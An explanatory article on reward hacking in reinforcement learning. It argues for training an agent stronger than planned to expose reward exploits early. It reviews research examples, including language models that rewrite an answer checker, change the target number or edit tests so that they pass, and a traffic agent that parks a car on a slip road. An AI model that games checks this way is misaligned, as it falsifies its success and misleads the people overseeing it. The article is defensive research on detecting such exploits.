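# Training stronger agents than planned to expose reward exploits early

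## What it means to test a reward with a stronger agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. People supply the reward, and it usually captures only roughly what they want. A weak system may never find a behaviour that scores well but isn't what they want, while a stronger system trained on the same reward may find one. Designers can therefore look for flaws in the reward early by training a system more capable than the one they plan to use and checking whether it does the job worse as its score rises.

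### Basic terms

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a beginner's guide to reinforcement learning, describes a loop between an agent and its environment. At every step the agent receives an observation, which may omit part of the environment's state, and chooses an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems it is a neural network, whose parameters determine how it behaves. A rollout is one pass through a task under a given policy. Training collects a batch of rollouts and adjusts the parameters so that actions leading to high total reward become more probable. Each adjustment is a training step. Language models also have a policy, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as a probability distribution over the possible completions of a prompt.

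The proxy reward is the score that training actually maximises. The true reward, which some language-model papers call the gold reward, measures what the designers want, and they use it only to judge the trained agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a recommender system meant to improve its users' well-being. Well-being is hard to measure, so engineers train on clicks or viewing time. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward. They call a reward misspecified when it fails to rank outputs in the order the true objective would. A proxy that scored every output ten points too high would not mislead an agent, because the ranking would stay the same.

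Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective, and an exploit is a behaviour that does so. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment that measures the two rewards separately. A language model receives some numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target using each number once. Given 3, 5 and 7 and the target 26, it could answer 3 × 7 + 5. The problem is in one file and the program that checks the answer is in another, and the model can rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. A model that changes the target to 15 and answers 3 + 5 + 7 gets the proxy reward but not the true reward, as does a model that rewrites the check so that it always passes. Khalifa and colleagues count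 a rollout as hacked exactly when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

The hack rate is the share of sampled attempts that exploit the reward. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open language model with three billion parameters, finished training in this environment with a hack rate of about 60%.

Onset is the first training step at which the hack rate reaches a stated threshold. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) sets the threshold at 50%. If the hack rate is 10% at step 80 and first reaches 50% at step 97, the onset is step 97. With a threshold of 10%, the onset would be step 80 or earlier, so onsets are comparable only if they use the same threshold.

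KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. For a trained distribution P and a starting distribution Q, it is the sum over all outputs x of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)), and it is zero when the two are identical. If a model starts out equally likely to choose either of two answers and training raises the probability of one to 90%, the divergence is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). At 99%, it is about 0.64. Lambert explains that developers commonly subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to discourage the policy from drifting away from the starting model.

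### Why a clean trial run can mislead

Most reward designers work by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward this way. That approach takes many training runs, so designers have reason to keep each run small to save compute. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, for example, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), tested the combined recipe in runs of 16,000, and made a single run of 100,000. Twenty of the smallest runs would use less compute than the largest one.

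Khatri and colleagues compared training methods, not rewards, and found that a method that looks better with a small compute budget can turn out worse with a large one. They could still forecast a large run by fitting an S-shaped curve to the early part of the run and extending it. But the curve describes the pass rate on math problems with automatically checkable answers, where a proxy and a true reward are nearly the same. In an environment with an exploit, the pass rate could follow such a curve while the true reward fell.

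Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward that does well in one training set-up also does well in others. In their small grid environment, an agent must find water before it can eat, and the true measure is how long it spends not hungry. They trained agents on many candidate rewards while varying the learning rate, the discount factor (how much future reward counts) or the algorithm. Some rewards that did well in one set-up did badly in another, and the rankings of rewards across set-ups were largely uncorrelated. They then asked 30 experts to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the same kind of task. About two thirds produced a reward overfitted to their own choices, and 53% wrote one whose best policy did something other than the task. The study did not vary the agent's strength as such, but it shows that a good trial result depends on both the reward and the training set-up,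 so it is weak evidence about the reward alone.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that hack rates rose sharply with model size within one model family, tested in a single environment: 0.08 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.48 at 7 billion and 0.65 at 14 billion. A designer who tried the reward only on the smallest model would have seen about eight hacks in a hundred attempts, and might well have dismissed them as noise.

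Checking the reward against stored data without training an agent takes even less compute, but can mislead just as badly. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) examines robots that generate 256 candidate plans and rank them with a reward learned from preference labels. One such reward, for opening a drawer, had an accuracy of 0.88 on held-out data, yet its scores for the candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. Another, for a hopping robot, looked nearly useless on the stored data (a correlation of 0.08) but ranked the plans fairly well (0.66). The stored data did not resemble the plans the search found, so learning how a reward behaves under optimization requires optimizing it.

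### The stress-test run

A stress-test run tests the reward with an agent stronger than the planned policy, which is the agent the designers intend to train and use. The designers keep the proxy reward and the task the same, train a more capable agent, and then measure the proxy reward and the true reward for both that agent and a weaker one. If both rewards are higher for the stronger agent, its extra capability went into the task. If the proxy reward rises or holds steady while the true reward falls, the stronger agent has probably found an exploit, and someone should look at what it is doing. If neither reward changes, the agent may not be stronger in any way that matters, and the run provides little evidence about the reward.

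In the standard account, from Pan and colleagues, a stronger agent is one with more optimization power, meaning that its training can effectively search a larger set of policies. Optimization power depends on four settings. Network size is the number of parameters in the policy. Action resolution is how finely the agent can choose its actions. For example, a simulated car might accelerate by any amount or only in coarse jumps. Observation fidelity is how accurately and completely the agent perceives its environment. A simulated health authority, for instance, sees an epidemic more clearly when it tests more of the population. The number of training steps sets how long the search lasts. Designers can raise any of the four without changing the reward. Pan and colleagues caution that larger models do not always make more capable agents, and they varied the other three settings partly to check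 that their results did not depend on network size alone.

In one of their traffic simulations, a learned policy controls a car joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy reward is the average speed of the vehicles. Smaller networks learn to merge, which slows the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. The many cars on the motorway never have to brake, so average speed rises, but the average journey gets longer because the stopped car never arrives. Judged by the proxy reward alone, the larger networks would seem to drive better.

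Pan and colleagues made such comparisons across nine proxy rewards to study how reward hacking depends on capability. A designer can make the same comparison for a single reward before committing to it. But the stronger agent often costs more than the planned one, so the method suits a small controller better than a language model that is already the largest its developer can afford. Even with such a model, the developer can train for longer on a narrow part of the task.

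Developers of large models currently rely on a different kind of search. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a dedicated "hack agent" that probes coding environments for exploits before training begins. In a typical exploit, an agent asked to repair a bug in an old version of some software downloads a newer version and copies the repair. The developers fixed the flaws that the hack agent found and reran it until it could find no successful exploit in any environment. They kept auditing during training in case the policy discovered shortcuts that the screening had missed, and the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2%. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that, despite audits before launch, its developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some fixes were for leaked answers and others for broken tasks, so not all of them closed exploits. A hack agent is told to look for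 exploits, whereas a stress-test run shows what training on the reward produces without that instruction, which is closer to what the planned policy will go through.

### Three questions the test might answer

Designers may want to know whether an exploit exists, which exploit it is, or when the planned policy would reach it. A stress-test run gives better evidence on some of these questions than on others.

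Testing a reward with a stronger agent is most useful for showing that an exploit exists. One agent that exploits the reward is enough to prove this, but an agent that behaves well is much weaker evidence that there is no exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, every model could rewrite the checking program, yet only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues put straight into reinforcement learning learned to cheat.

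The right repair depends on which exploit the agent uses. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated by changing the target number. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was first trained on worked examples that included a few instances of cheating, almost always overwrote the check instead. Locking the file that contains the check would have stopped the larger model's exploit but not the smaller one's. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the worked examples rather than to size. Whatever the cause, a stronger agent may reveal a different exploit from the one the planned policy would settle on, so designers who patch only what they have seen may miss the other.

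The onset of reward hacking is the hardest thing to predict from such a run. A designer who cannot close every loophole would like to know how long training can safely continue. Deng and colleagues found that, even with the same starting model, onset shifts with the learning rate, the order of the training problems and the number of attempts per problem. It also varies between repeated runs of the same recipe, and a model that hacks more often before training can take longer to reach the onset threshold. They therefore predict a distribution of onset steps instead of a single step, and they extrapolate from small runs to a larger target. An onset observed in one stronger agent is a single draw from a different distribution than the planned policy's, and how well such draws forecast the planned policy's onset is an empirical question.

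All of these answers depend on some measure of the true reward. Without one, the stopped car on the slip road would count as a success. In an arithmetic game, the true reward can be measured exactly and with almost no effort. Pan and colleagues observe that in traffic control or epidemic response, designers may see the true reward only sporadically or not at all.

A stress test needs that measure for far fewer rollouts than training would. The *MiMo-V2.6* run used about 25,000 rollouts for every training step. When Pan and colleagues sorted finished policies into acceptable and problematic ones, they estimated the true reward of each from between 5 and 32 rollouts. If an expert needed an hour to judge one rollout, judging 32 would take most of a working week, while judging 25,000 for a single training step would take more than a decade of full-time work. So a measure much too slow to train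 on can still be good enough to test with, provided the exploit is common. An exploit that appears in one rollout in a hundred would be absent from a sample of 32 about 72% of the time.

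## Why a stronger agent settles on a different behaviour

Training pushes an agent towards the behaviour that earns the most proxy reward among those it can carry out. A stronger agent can carry out more behaviours, so a different one may earn the most. In principle the new behaviour earns at least as much proxy reward as the old one, but its true reward may be higher or lower.

### The argument from nested policies

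Suppose that the stronger agent can follow every policy that the weaker agent can, and some others. Let w be the weaker agent's policy with the highest proxy reward, and s the stronger agent's. The stronger agent could also have followed w, so the proxy reward of s cannot be lower than that of w. If it is higher, then the weaker agent could not follow s, so s could not have appeared in the weaker agent's runs. The true reward plays no part in the choice of s, so s may have a higher or lower true reward than w.

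*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans a house. To the owner, a clean attic is worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the proxy reward is the number of clean rooms. Suppose we add a battery that limits how many rooms the robot can clean. With enough charge for one room, it might clean the kitchen, for a true reward of 3. With enough for two, it might clean the attic and the bedroom, which raises the proxy reward from 1 to 2 but lowers the true reward to 2.5. With enough for three, it cleans the whole house and the true reward is 5.5. Designers who planned to use the two-room robot but tested the reward on the three-room robot would see nothing wrong.

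Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. Extra capability enlarges the set, so it can add such pairs but never remove them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which studies agents that plan with a flawed model of their environment, uses the same reasoning to show that a problem avoidable on the largest set of policies is avoidable on every subset. A proof that the stronger agent has no opposed pair would therefore cover the weaker agent too. A clean training run isn't such a proof, because the three-room robot behaves perfectly even though its set of policies contains the pair that makes the two-room robot go wrong.

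Whether the sets nest depends on how designers strengthen the agent. A wider network can reproduce a narrower one by setting its extra weights to zero. With sharper observations, the sets nest if the policy can ignore or blur the added detail. With longer training, they nest if the designers keep earlier versions of the policy and pick the one with the highest proxy reward. To vary action resolution, Pan and colleagues rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step size. Going from steps of 1 to 0.5 keeps all the old actions, but going from 1 to 0.4 does not, because no multiple of 0.4 equals 1.

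### Where training departs from the argument

The argument compares the best policies in each set, but Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often settles on worse ones, so better optimization can change behaviour abruptly. In one widely studied simulation of a running robot, researchers obtained a cartwheeling policy that scored so far above earlier ones that it broke the simulator.

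*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains one way training can stall. In the simplest version of its model, the policy computes each output's probability from a score. Training raises that score at a rate equal to the output's current probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average. If a mediocre output has a probability of 0.3 and an advantage of 0.2, its score rises at a rate of 0.06. If an excellent output has a probability of 0.001 and an advantage of 0.8, its score rises at a rate of 0.0008, which is 75 times slower. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay stuck near mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. If the output that the proxy rates as excellent is an exploit, a stalled agent will look well behaved.

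Larger networks also often train badly. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that an enlarged network performs worse than the baseline. Enlarging only the layer that combines the features extracted from the image hurt performance nearly as much as enlarging the whole network. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists remedies from other research, including layer normalisation, shortcut connections between layers and removing weak connections. The training method matters too. According to *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), earlier work found that enlarging the network that chooses actions made performance worse, but with a self-supervised method much deeper networks could reach new kinds of goals.

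Designers can partly check for these failures by comparing the agents' proxy rewards. If a larger network earns less proxy reward than the smaller one, its training has not found the best policy available to it, so its good behaviour shows little about whether the reward can be exploited. Equal proxy rewards are harder to interpret, because both agents may have found the best policy or the larger one may have stalled where the smaller one did.

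### A worked example on the motorway

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic behind the merging car in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation. Ten cars are driving along a motorway and an eleventh is about to join. If it merges, all eleven travel at 20 metres per second, and each covers a 600-metre stretch in 30 seconds.

If the joining car stops on the slip road instead, the other ten travel at 24 metres per second. The mean speed is then (10 × 24 + 0) / 11, or 21.8 metres per second, so the proxy reward is higher. The ten moving cars take 25 seconds each, but the stopped car is still waiting when the episode ends after 270 seconds. If its wait counts as its travel time, the mean travel time is (10 × 25 + 270) / 11, or about 47 seconds, which is more than 50% longer than when the car merges.

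The stopped car adds one zero to the average of eleven speeds however long it waits, but its travel time grows with every second. In an episode of 600 seconds, the mean travel time would be 77 seconds and the mean speed would still be 21.8 metres per second. The exploit also depends on how many cars are on the motorway. With ten, stopping gives a higher reward as soon as they exceed 22 metres per second, because 10 × 22 / 11 is 20. With only two, they would have to reach 30.

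### Switching

Pan and colleagues define a phase transition as a capability threshold at which the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. Such a drop can occur when the training reward from an exploit rises gradually with capability until it exceeds the training reward from the honest behaviour.

Suppose a clumsy controller can stop the joining car only with its bonnet sticking out into the lane, so the other cars still have to slow down, while a more precise controller can stop it further back. The table uses the same invented road.

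| What the joining car does | Speed of the other ten (m/s) | Mean speed, the proxy (m/s) | Mean travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 20 | 20.0 | 30 |
| Stops, badly in the way | 21 | 19.1 | 51 |
| Stops, slightly in the way | 22 | 20.0 | 49 |
| Stops, well clear | 24 | 21.8 | 47 |

An agent that always takes the higher proxy reward will merge until stopping would raise the others' speed above 22, and from then on it will stop instead. The two behaviours earn the same proxy reward at the switch, so the proxy reward curve has no jump and goes from flat at 20 to rising. But the mean travel time jumps from 30 to 49 seconds at the same point. As control improves further, the travel time falls slightly, to 47 seconds.

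Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that if the reward for each action changes by at most δ, the best achievable total changes by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward change of 0.001, the total can change by at most 0.1. But the paper also proves that when two actions are tied for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one to the other.

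A change in capability can also change which policy is best. In an example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), an agent must outrun a treadmill to reach a room where it collects a reward of 10. A slight change in speed doesn't affect the best policy if the agent is much faster than the treadmill, but if the agent is only just faster, a slight change can put the room out of reach and make a different policy best.

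In practice the switch is often less abrupt, because many training algorithms add an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the policy's choices random. Xu proves that with this bonus the optimal policy changes gradually with the reward. For example, the odds of stopping rather than merging might be e^(d/0.5), where d is the exploit's lead in mean speed, in metres per second. The agent would then stop the car 12% of the time when the exploit was 1 metre per second behind, half the time when the two were level, and 88% of the time when it was 1 metre per second ahead. The true reward would fall gradually as agents got stronger, and designers who examine a weaker agent closely may catch the exploit before it becomes the usual behaviour.

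### Discovery

An exploit may also earn a high reward from the start, but the weaker agent never finds it. If the agent never happens to stop the car on the slip road, it will keep merging at a mean speed of 20. A stronger agent that tries stopping once and is rewarded for it can go straight to a mean speed of 21.8. The mean travel time rises from 30 to 47 seconds in the same step, so both curves jump.

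If each attempt independently has a probability p of finding the exploit, the chance that N attempts find it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in 10,000, the chance is 9.5% in 1,000 attempts, 63% in 10,000 and 99.3% in 50,000. When p is one in a million, 50,000 attempts give only a 4.9% chance. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 0.69/p attempts.

A stronger agent can improve these odds by making more attempts. Deng and colleagues tested 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt and found that hacking starts earlier with more rollouts, which fits the formula. For an exploit with a probability of one in a thousand per rollout, going from 16 to 64 rollouts would raise the chance of finding it on a single prompt from 1.6% to 6.2%.

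A stronger agent can also raise p by carrying out the exploit more reliably. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies language models on coding tasks in which they can rewrite the tests. The models first tried to hack and failed, then went back to solving the problems legitimately, and later returned to hacking and succeeded. p is the probability that a model attempts the exploit multiplied by the probability that the attempt works. Suppose a weak model tries to rewrite the tests once in 100 rollouts, and one try in 100 works. Its p is one in 10,000, and the chance of at least one successful exploit in 256 rollouts is 2.5%. If a stronger model tries just as often but succeeds half the time, its p is one in 200 and the chance rises to 72%.

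These figures hold p fixed, but training changes it. Practice at the honest solution may make the exploit rarer before the agent first meets it, but once an exploit succeeds, training reinforces it. Shang and colleagues prove a limit on how fast this can happen. If the proxy and the true reward differ only on outputs that are improbable at the start, then for a certain length of training the policy stays close to the one that the true reward would have produced. This holds even if every output, however rare, contributes to each update. The starting probability that their guarantee allows shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so making an exploit ten times rarer extends the guaranteed safe period by only a fixed amount. Their proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, so the formula does not give a number of steps for a real model.

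Plots of repeated runs can help distinguish switching from discovery. With switching, runs should change behaviour at roughly the same capability, and the proxy reward should change slope without jumping. With discovery, luck decides which runs find the exploit, so runs near the threshold should fall into two groups, one with high proxy reward and low true reward and the other with the reverse. Pan and colleagues report a rapid rise in proxy reward at their phase transitions, which looks more like discovery. But an exploit whose value climbs steeply with capability could look similar if the tested agents differ widely in size.

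A more direct test is to start the weaker agent from a policy that already performs the exploit, then continue training on the proxy reward. If the agent keeps the exploit, it had only failed to find it in its original training. If it switches to the honest behaviour, the exploit probably earned less reward at that level of capability. This matters to designers because an agent of the planned strength that has only failed to find an exploit may still find it in a longer or luckier run.

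### When optimising a proxy does harm

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Several theorems give conditions under which this must happen to a proxy reward, and others describe cases where it does not have to.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose proxy includes only some of them. In its example, a recommender system has four attributes, which are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is their sum, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7, for a true reward of 16. As the agent shifts resources towards the proxy, the true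 reward rises to a peak of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. If the agent continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the true reward is 14.1, lower than at the start. With an agent too weak to get past the peak, the proxy would have looked excellent because the true reward would only have risen.

Their main theorem identifies when optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually leave the person arbitrarily badly off. Moving the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall very low. In the same model, the agent can avoid this harm by holding the missing attributes at their starting values, since every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. The person can also avoid it by repeatedly revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters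 most, provided that the agent works slowly enough between revisions and wastes nothing.

Skalse and colleagues consider a stricter requirement, that a proxy never rank two policies in the wrong order. They prove that when the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, the only proxies that meet this requirement either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. This holds even if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy. For a finite list of policies, an imperfect proxy with no reversals does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies must not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state.

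Since most neural-network policies can vary their probabilities continuously, nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable for weak and strong agents alike. Designers therefore cannot use the theorem to predict which agent will hack. Skalse and colleagues warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", because the pairs of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order may include policies that training never reaches.

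Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy reward ends up lowering the true reward in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended them to make proxies at various distances from the true reward, and increased the optimization pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Random rewards differ from those a careful designer would write, so this figure can't be used as an estimate for real projects, but it shows that an imperfect proxy often does no such damage even under heavy optimization.

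They explain the fall in true reward geometrically. If each policy is plotted by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction, so the true reward also rises at first as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each further turn carries the same risk. A slightly different proxy can also lead training to a different corner of the solid, so that the final policy changes abruptly, much like switching.

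Karwowski and colleagues can compute a stopping point that provably avoids the fall if they have an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. But stopping there lost a large share of the reward, between 10% and 44% on average depending on the environment, and designers seldom know the angle.

The distribution of the proxy's errors also matters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result about the tail of this distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. As the tail gets heavier relative to the spread of the true reward, strong optimization first becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest scores increasingly belong to outputs with huge errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two have a starting probability of 49% each, and the proxy ranks them correctly. The third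 has a starting probability of 2% and the highest proxy reward, mainly because of a spurious feature. The proxy looks informative on typical outputs, yet strong optimization concentrates on the third.

Some errors in a proxy reward are harmless or even helpful. Shang and colleagues show that rewarding a mediocre output too little can speed up learning by keeping the policy from getting stuck on it. An error's effect depends on its size, the starting policy and the training method, so a proxy that is harmless for one agent can harm another.

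Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the limiting case of capability, an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy based on outcomes. Under their conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. One strong condition is that outcomes fall into groups, and knowing the value of one group reveals nothing about the others. They also prove that some proxies with very little information still do better than an uninformed policy if the optimisation is weak enough, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Designers can usually patch a single failure once they find it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that complex environments allow far too many failures to list and rule out in advance.

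## Larger networks: the nine-reward experiment

The most direct evidence on network size comes from Pan and colleagues, who wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks and trained networks of many sizes on each reward. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards. For four of those five, it dropped sharply once the networks passed a certain size.

### The four tasks

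In the traffic task, a learned policy controls a few cars that share the road with simulated human drivers. These drivers go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. For each of its cars, the policy observes the position and speed of that car and of the nearest cars ahead and behind, and it sets the car's acceleration. One road layout has a slip road joining a motorway, and another has a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

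In the COVID task, the policy acts as a health authority. The simulation bases its population's hospitals, testing rate and infection rate on data from Austin, Texas. Each day the policy receives test results but not the true number of infections, and it can tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions, which have five levels. Tighter restrictions slow the virus but harm the economy.

Riverraid is an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. The policy sees the raw screen image and picks one of eighteen actions, which move the plane or fire its gun.

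The glucose task simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes who eats meals and wears a glucose monitor with noisy readings. Every five minutes, the policy receives the last four hours of readings and insulin doses and sets the next dose.

The agents were trained with three algorithms. Traffic and COVID use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. The glucose task uses soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus like the one described earlier. Riverraid uses IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. Pan and colleagues kept the settings from earlier code where it existed, except for the learning rate and network size. Using several algorithms makes it less likely that any pattern across the tasks is a quirk of one training method.

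### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues sort the flaws in their proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes everything the designers care about but gives some of it the wrong weight. For example, it might penalise hard acceleration too lightly and so allow too much pollution. An ontological error replaces the intended quantity with a different one meant to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of journey time. A scope error measures the right kind of thing over too small an area or too short a period. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its motorways might push congestion onto local streets.

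| Task | What the designers want | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Uses average speed in place of journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
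| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Penalises health costs too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Same | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Same | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
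| Glucose | Low cost of treatment | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweighted proxies failed, compared with four of the other five. A plausible reason is that a misweighted proxy still penalises every harm at least a little, so an exploit has to gain more reward elsewhere than it loses. An ontological error can leave a harm unpenalised. For example, the average-speed proxy does not penalise the time that the stopped car spends waiting.

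Nine proxies are too few to settle the matter, though. If the five failures had been distributed among them at random, there would have been a one-in-six chance that the misweighted group contained at most one. The lane-change proxy also shows that a wrong weight alone can cause a failure.

Five of the nine proxies failed, but that share is not an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice. Pan and colleagues built every proxy to be flawed, and three of the five failures come from the same traffic simulator.

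### How they changed the size

Each agent has an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates how much reward will follow. The training algorithm uses this estimate to check whether an action turned out better than expected. Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of both networks together, always keeping the actor and critic the same size. The largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. In a plain network with several equally wide layers, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so a hundredfold increase at a fixed depth means layers about ten times wider.

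They trained networks of each size on the proxy reward and then scored the finished policies on the true reward. In the five failures, the larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward than the smaller ones. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the larger networks trained badly and got worse at everything.

In the four cases with a phase transition, a designer who extrapolated only from networks below the threshold would have missed the problem. The glucose task had no such threshold, so a designer comparing a few small networks might have noticed the decline early.

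The experiment enlarged the actor and the critic together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. A larger actor can follow more policies, as in the argument from nested sets. A larger critic leaves the set of policies unchanged but may help training find a better one within it. If the critic was responsible, a small actor might also be able to perform the exploit, and training had merely failed to find it. Designers planning to use a small network could test this by pairing a small actor with a large critic.

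### What the larger networks did

The larger networks plainly failed at the task when they left the joining cars stopped on the slip road. The COVID case is less clear-cut. Larger networks learned to tighten restrictions earlier than smaller ones did, which kept both the use of intensive-care beds and the average level of restrictions low. They therefore did well on health and the economy, the two goals the proxy covers. The true reward fell because it also includes the political cost of imposing restrictions before there are clear signs of infection, which might provoke unrest.

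Some health officials would call that good policy. Whether it counts as reward hacking depends on the weight given to unrest in the true reward, which Pan and colleagues chose. A designer who saw this result in a stress-test run would have to decide whether the proxy was missing something important or the larger network had found a better plan. The run would still be useful because it would reveal a disagreement that the smaller networks' behaviour had hidden.

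This difficulty is greater in the glucose task. Its proxy is a medical measure of risk, chiefly the danger of low blood sugar. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits, for a patient who cannot afford the safest option. Larger networks lowered the risk further but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger networks' treatment cost more overall.

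At those prices, avoiding one emergency visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin, which would last a patient taking ten extra units a day about fourteen months. The extra insulin therefore saves money only if it prevents more than one visit in that time. A richer patient, or one with good insurance, might gladly pay for the lower risk. This case shows that larger networks can do better on one reasonable goal while doing worse on another, but it is weak evidence that they do something nobody would want, and the stopped cars are much stronger evidence of that.

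### Where larger networks did no harm

For four proxies, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. Three of these were misweighted, meaning that the designers had got the importance of one goal wrong. The traffic proxy penalised acceleration too lightly, the COVID proxy penalised health costs too lightly, and the Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. These three cases show that more capability does not always expose a flawed reward.

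These results have two possible explanations. The proxy's best policy may be good enough on the true reward, which would make the flaw harmless at any network size, or there may be an exploit that none of the tested networks found.

In the fourth case, Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid plane for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, which they call a "pacifist" run, and judged it by the game's score. The proxy and the true reward rose together as the networks grew. Larger networks generally shot less, but they steered better, survived much longer and earned points for the checkpoints they passed. This is surprising because players score by destroying enemies, so one might expect a penalty for shooting to stop a strong agent from scoring altogether.

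The proxy worked here because a plane that stays alive normally has to fly forward, and flying forward earns points. But some agents exploited a simulator bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. A halted plane can survive without firing a shot, which earns a high proxy reward, but it passes no checkpoints.

So an exploit existed for a proxy that the table records as harmless. The trend across network sizes was good, so a designer who looked only at that trend would have missed the agents that had stopped playing. Watching individual agents in a stress-test run is therefore worthwhile, especially any with a high proxy reward and an unusually low true reward. The right repair also differs from that in the other cases, since designers could fix the simulator and leave the reward as it is.

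### Hacking despite a positive correlation

To check whether the failing proxies simply had little connection to what the designers wanted, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to 1 (they always rise together). For a given network size, they took two saved versions of the policy, one from the first 1% of training and the other with the highest proxy reward. They ran each version for 30 rollouts and calculated the correlation.

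The correlation between the proxy and the true reward was clearly positive in most cases. It was lower for the trained policy than for the early one, but still high. Of the four environments checked, only the merging task with the average-speed proxy had a negative correlation. Reward hacking therefore occurred even where the proxy and the true reward mostly rose and fell together.

Thirty rollouts give only a rough estimate of the correlation. A measured value of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.17 to 0.73. This precision is enough to distinguish a strong positive correlation from none, but not to rank proxies with similar correlations.

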